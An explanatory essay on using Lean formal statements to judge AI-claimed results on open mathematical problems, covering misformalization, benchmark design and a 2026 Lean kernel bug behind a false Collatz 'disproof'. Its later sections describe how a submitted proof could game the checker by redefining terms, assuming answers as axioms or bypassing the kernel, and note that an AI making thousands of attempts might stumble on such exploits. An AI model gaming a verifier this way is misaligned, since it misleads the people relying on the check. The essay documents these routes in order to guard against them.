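*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* also tested AI reviewers on 92 problems with known labels, asking about six types of error in each, for 552 questions in all. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its error reports were correct (about 77 of 320). Both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on missing or extra conditions and on wrong definitions. They did worst when the Lean misrepresented the claim in some other way, or when the informal problem was itself wrong. Most of the labels came from errors that people had reported or corrected, so the 91% measures how well AI finds errors that people have already found. These models are also about a year old, and the ones that audited AnnalsChallenge are much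 stronger.

False alarms depend partly on the prompt. In Firsching's thread, Adam Marks recommended telling Claude to act as a pedantic mathematician and find at least one critical flaw. This uncovered real mistakes in Marks's own statements, but it also produced flimsy complaints, as one might expect from a prompt that doesn't allow the answer "none". The AnnalsChallenge prompt didn't require the AI to find a flaw, and it invited proofs and disproofs. If an AI reviewer backs its complaint with a short disproof that Lean accepts, the complaint is not a false alarm, but a person still has to decide what the statement should have been.

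That decision is harder when a term has several accepted meanings. Browning and colleagues were surprised to find that authors in some fields leave the choice to unstated convention. For example, a "solution" of an equation may be an ordinary function or one of several weaker kinds of object, and papers don't always specify which. Each meaning can give a sensible theorem, so no disproof would reveal that the wrong meaning was chosen.

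## Can the statements be used to judge a major AI result?

The statements can be used to judge a major AI result if someone compares the Lean statement with the original question. The best reason to use Formal Conjectures is that its statements are public before the proofs. A company that writes its own Lean statement for a result it is about to announce can choose definitions that suit its argument, even without meaning to, but it can't do this with a statement that other people published months earlier.

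This matters more now that Lean proofs often appear before anyone outside the project has understood the argument. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow observes in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that mathematicians have begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they write it up in a way others can follow.

On the Lean chat server, Rute (2025) recommended "challenge files", each with one theorem ending in `sorry`, as fixed targets for formal proofs, but added that a target could itself be misformalized. Less than a week later, Vergo and Skrivan (2026) discussed a claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The claimant relied on a public Lean statement from another collection. Tomas Skrivan thought the statement was wrong, partly because the time T for which a solution lasts was a real number, and therefore finite. The famous problem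 is about solutions that last forever, and mathematicians have long known that smooth solutions exist for a short time. This statement was also public before the proof, so early publication prevents people from tailoring a statement to a proof but doesn't make the statement faithful.

### Three announcements in 2026

#### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map in three variables sends each point (x, y, z) to a point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant is another polynomial, calculated from the partial derivatives. The Jacobian conjecture is that, in any number of variables, a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample in three variables found with Claude Fable 5. Firsching and colleagues report that a Lean proof in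 Formal Conjectures confirmed the counterexample, using the statement of the conjecture that was already there.

They don't name anyone who compared that statement with the source, but this matters little here because people can check the counterexample without Lean. The check is to calculate one determinant and find two points that the map sends to the same place. A known theorem shows that every counterexample over the complex numbers has two such points.

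A faulty statement could have had a much easier counterexample. In arithmetic modulo a prime p, the one-variable map x − xᵖ has derivative 1 − pxᵖ⁻¹, which equals 1 because p counts as 0. But the map sends both 0 and 1 to 0, so it has no inverse. A Lean statement that didn't exclude such number systems would be trivially false. Alpöge's counterexample doesn't depend on such an error.

#### The Hopf problem

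The Hopf problem is whether the six-dimensional sphere has a *complex structure*. This is a way to cover the sphere with overlapping patches and label the points in each patch with three complex numbers, so that the change of labels between patches is differentiable in the complex sense. Alpöge announced that such a structure exists. Boris Alexeev, who had run Aristotle on Problem 124, published a Lean proof in a separate repository, again of the statement already in Formal Conjectures.

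The comparison with the source is more important here. Mathematicians have known for decades that the six-sphere has an *almost complex structure*, a smooth rule for multiplying directions by the imaginary number i at each point, which need not come from complex coordinates. If a Lean statement required only this structure, an old construction would prove it, and no quick calculation would show that the statement was too weak. Firsching and colleagues say that every result on an open conjecture triggers a manual inspection, but they don't say who inspected this one.

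#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without bound in a finite time. Charles Fefferman wrote the official description, which has four alternatives:

| Claim | In all of space | In a repeating pattern |
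|---|---|---|
| With no outside force, a smooth start always leads to a smooth solution that lasts forever | A | B |
| For some smooth start and some smooth outside force, no such solution exists | C | D |

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced proofs of C and D. The successful attempt used about 10,000 AI agents and took 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours on the Lean version. According to Firsching and colleagues, the Lean statement is the one from Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, apart from changes to imports, tags, namespace and notation. Google DeepMind competes with OpenAI, so there is little reason to suspect it of writing the statement to suit OpenAI's proof.

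At first, Lean was also the main reason to believe the result. The written proof is 166 pages long, and the physicist Gregory Eyink said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that probably nobody had completely verified it. Even a perfect Lean check would not rule out gaps in the written proof, because the kernel checks only the Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) makes the same objection in its subtitle.

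The Lean statement needs to require a smooth force, because C is easy without that condition. One can choose any motion of an incompressible fluid that speeds up without limit as time approaches 1, substitute it into the equations, and define the outside force as whatever is left over. The equations then hold by construction, but the force usually becomes infinite at time 1 too. The hard part is making the large terms cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth at time 1 and beyond. A statement that required smoothness only before time 1 would leave out this difficulty.

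Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says the crucial step humans must still do is to compare the Lean statement with the intended one. Firsching and colleagues vouch that OpenAI's statement matches their own. They don't name anyone who compared their own statement with Fefferman's text, beyond the review that every statement in the collection receives. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". This is good evidence that forced blowup counts as an answer, but it isn't a check of the Lean code.

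According to Scientific American, most experts write the problem without the force, assuming that it doesn't affect whether the fluid blows up. But A is about fluids with no outside force, while C allows one, so A and C could both be true. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), a paper on a possible route to unforced blowup, describes A and B as still open.

The official text allows the force, so this is not a misformalization, and nobody changed the question after seeing the answer. But OpenAI had given A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, and the groups allowed to use a force succeeded. So AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem as Clay posed it, but did not prove that an undisturbed fluid can blow up. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

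### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI published with Thomas Bloom in September 2026, applies the same idea to many problems at once. Bloom chose from the 652 problems then open on the Erdős Problems site, taking only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. He describes the selection as personal. For instance, seven of the problems are about Sidon sets, sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different.

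The benchmark has 68 conjectures but only 65 problems, partly because the Hadwiger–Nelson problem appears three times, with the number of colours needed equal to 5, 6 and 7. Proving one of these disproves the other two, so a single discovery could add three points to a score.

Bloom reviewed the Lean statements and, where Erdős had left several candidate questions for a problem, chose the one that best captured the problem's spirit, usually the hardest. Earlier statements of Problems 7 and 128 were trivial because each lacked a condition. In the published list, Problem 7 requires moduli greater than 1, and Problem 128 concerns induced subgraphs.

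Epoch AI reports no faulty statement among the 68, but the list is slightly loose in one place. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, is about how many edges guarantee that a graph contains every *tree* (a connected graph with no closed loops) with k + 1 vertices. For a graph with n vertices, the list requires at least (k − 1)n/2 + 1 edges, while Bloom's summary of the solution, after a relabelling of k, requires *more than* (k − 1)n/2. These differ when (k − 1)n is odd. For n = 3 and k = 2, the first requires three edges and the second only two.

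If the Lean statement follows the list, it is therefore slightly weaker than the conjecture in Bloom's summary. The difference did not matter, because GPT-6 Astra's argument proves the stronger version, which is that a graph with m edges that lacks one of these trees must satisfy 2m ≤ (k − 1)n.

Reading the solutions is also a good way to test the statements. Problem 1, which Erdős dated to 1931, is about sets of n whole numbers between 1 and N whose subsets all have different sums. The powers 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹ form such a set, with N equal to half of 2ⁿ. The question is whether N must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. If a Lean statement had wrongly fixed that fraction at one half, the set {3, 5, 6, 7} would have disproved it, since 7 is less than half of 16. But for every fraction, however small, GPT-6 Astra found sets with N below that fraction of 2ⁿ, so a mistake of this kind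 can't explain its result.

The proof for Problem 126 establishes much more than the problem asks. Given n whole numbers, the problem concerns how many primes divide at least one sum of two of them. Erdős and Turán proved that this count is at least a constant times log n, and Erdős asked whether it grows faster than log n. GPT-6 Astra proved that it is at least a constant times √n. An argument that exploits a gap in the wording seldom proves so much more than the statement requires. Bloom cautions that these proofs still need proper study, though Lean leaves little doubt that they are correct.

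By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI had listed 17 solutions, covering a quarter of the conjectures. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the benchmark began. Many of the 17 came from outside Epoch AI, which lists such solutions for context but doesn't count them towards any model's score.

### Problems that were no longer open

Seventeen is also the number of solved problems in FC100OpenSet1, the random sample of 100 open conjectures. Firsching and colleagues divide them as follows:

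- 13 now have a formal proof. In one case, researchers settled a conjecture of Stephan's from the OEIS.
- 1 follows from the solution of a related conjecture.
- 3 turned out to have answers in the existing literature.

New work therefore settled 14, a lower share than in Bloom's selection, even though Bloom looked for difficult problems. Famous problems probably attract more attempts.

If the three old answers in the sample of 100 are typical, about 30 of the 1,029 conjectures listed as open in the collection in May already had published answers, though the sample is small and the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 87. Bloom's selection has had no such case so far, since all 17 solutions appeared after June 2026.

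### When the checker is at fault

All the errors described so far are in the statement or its reputation. Lean can also accept a proof that it should reject, and guarding against that takes different tools.

The first is a short list of permitted axioms. Firsching and colleagues allow Lean's three standard axioms. One makes two claims equal if each implies the other, another makes equivalent objects equal when they are grouped together, and the third allows choosing an element from any nonempty collection. They exclude the axiom behind `sorry`. They also exclude one that lets a compiled program's output count as proof, since the reader would then have to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

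A dishonest or merely opportunistic submission can obey this list and still cheat, for example by changing what a symbol in the theorem means. Firsching and colleagues therefore also run two separate programs, SafeVerify and Comparator, and inspect the solutions by hand. The organization that develops Lean maintains Comparator. Epoch AI, which requires it for every solution, describes how its setup blocks several tricks:

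| What a submission might do | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Alter its own copy of Mathlib or Lean | Only the proof's source code goes to the checker, which has a clean copy |
| Run harmful code while Lean compiles the file | Comparator compiles the file in a sealed-off environment |
| Prove a theorem that only resembles the conjecture | The statement must be identical to the trusted copy |
| Redefine a term in the conjecture | Every definition behind the statement must be identical too |
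| Assume the answer as an axiom | Comparator allows only the three standard axioms |
| Bypass the kernel | Comparator runs the whole proof through the kernel again |

Comparator doesn't compare the trusted copy with the mathematical source. It also relies on the kernel, and in July 2026 the kernel had a fault.

#### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it.

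It was invalid. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained why in a postmortem quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean users can define a new type using existing ones, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To handle such a nested definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. If the original type had a parameter that none of its parts used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked the expression the user had supplied for it. A nonsensical expression there could lead to a proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows.

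Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the fault, because an earlier stage of the software catches the bad expression. Triggering it required a program that passes definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura calls it a mistake in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying theory.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's example to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Within an hour, the developers proposed a repair that makes the kernel check those unused parameters, and they released corrected versions the same day. The release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), confirm that Comparator was also vulnerable to the fault.

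The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel. Nanoda did check the unused parameters but had an unrelated fault, which its developers had fixed before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes several repairs on 21 August for further faults, some of which OpenAI's internal models had found. One false proof from that batch also passed nanoda, though the developers believed that another kernel, lean4lean, would have rejected it. The Collatz fault was present in lean4lean as well as Lean, but not in an up-to-date nanoda. Running a proof through both nanoda and lean4lean is therefore safer than choosing one.

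A kernel fault and a misformalization can both lead to a false claim that a conjecture has been settled, but they need different repairs. The Collatz fault was in the kernel, not the statement, and the same trick would have "proved" the conjecture just as well. After a kernel fix, people should recheck existing proofs, whereas correcting a statement affects only the proofs that depend on it. For an honest proof, the statement is a much greater risk than the kernel, because the audit found 14 unfaithful statements in 100, while the Collatz fault required unusual code. But a system that makes thousands of attempts and stops when Lean accepts one might find such code without anyone intending it.

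The project's frozen snapshot `bench-v1-lean4.27.0` uses a version of Lean older than these repairs, so a proof of a statement from that snapshot needs a second check with a current kernel.

### When an accepted proof answers the intended problem

Five conditions would make it reasonable to accept a Lean proof as the answer to a major problem:

1. The statement and all its definitions were public before the work on the proof began, and the announcement identifies the exact version and lists any changes.
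2. A specialist who had no part in the proof has compared that version with the original source, and has put their name to the comparison.
3. The announcement describes the question as the source poses it, including any freedom, such as an outside force, that people usually leave out.
4. Comparator accepts the proof with only the three standard axioms, and current versions of Lean's kernel and at least one independent kernel accept it too.
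5. Someone has read enough of the argument to see how it overcomes the known difficulty.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result meets the first condition well, and the company's announcement was clear about the force. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository includes instructions for running Comparator, so outsiders can repeat that check. A specialist in fluid equations and a Lean expert could check the second condition in far less time than it would take to read 166 pages, and their signed comparison would be useful for every later proof of the same statement. The fifth condition takes the longest to check. For the Jacobian counterexample, this requires only a short calculation, but for Navier–Stokes someone has to follow how the force stays smooth while the fluid's speed becomes infinite.
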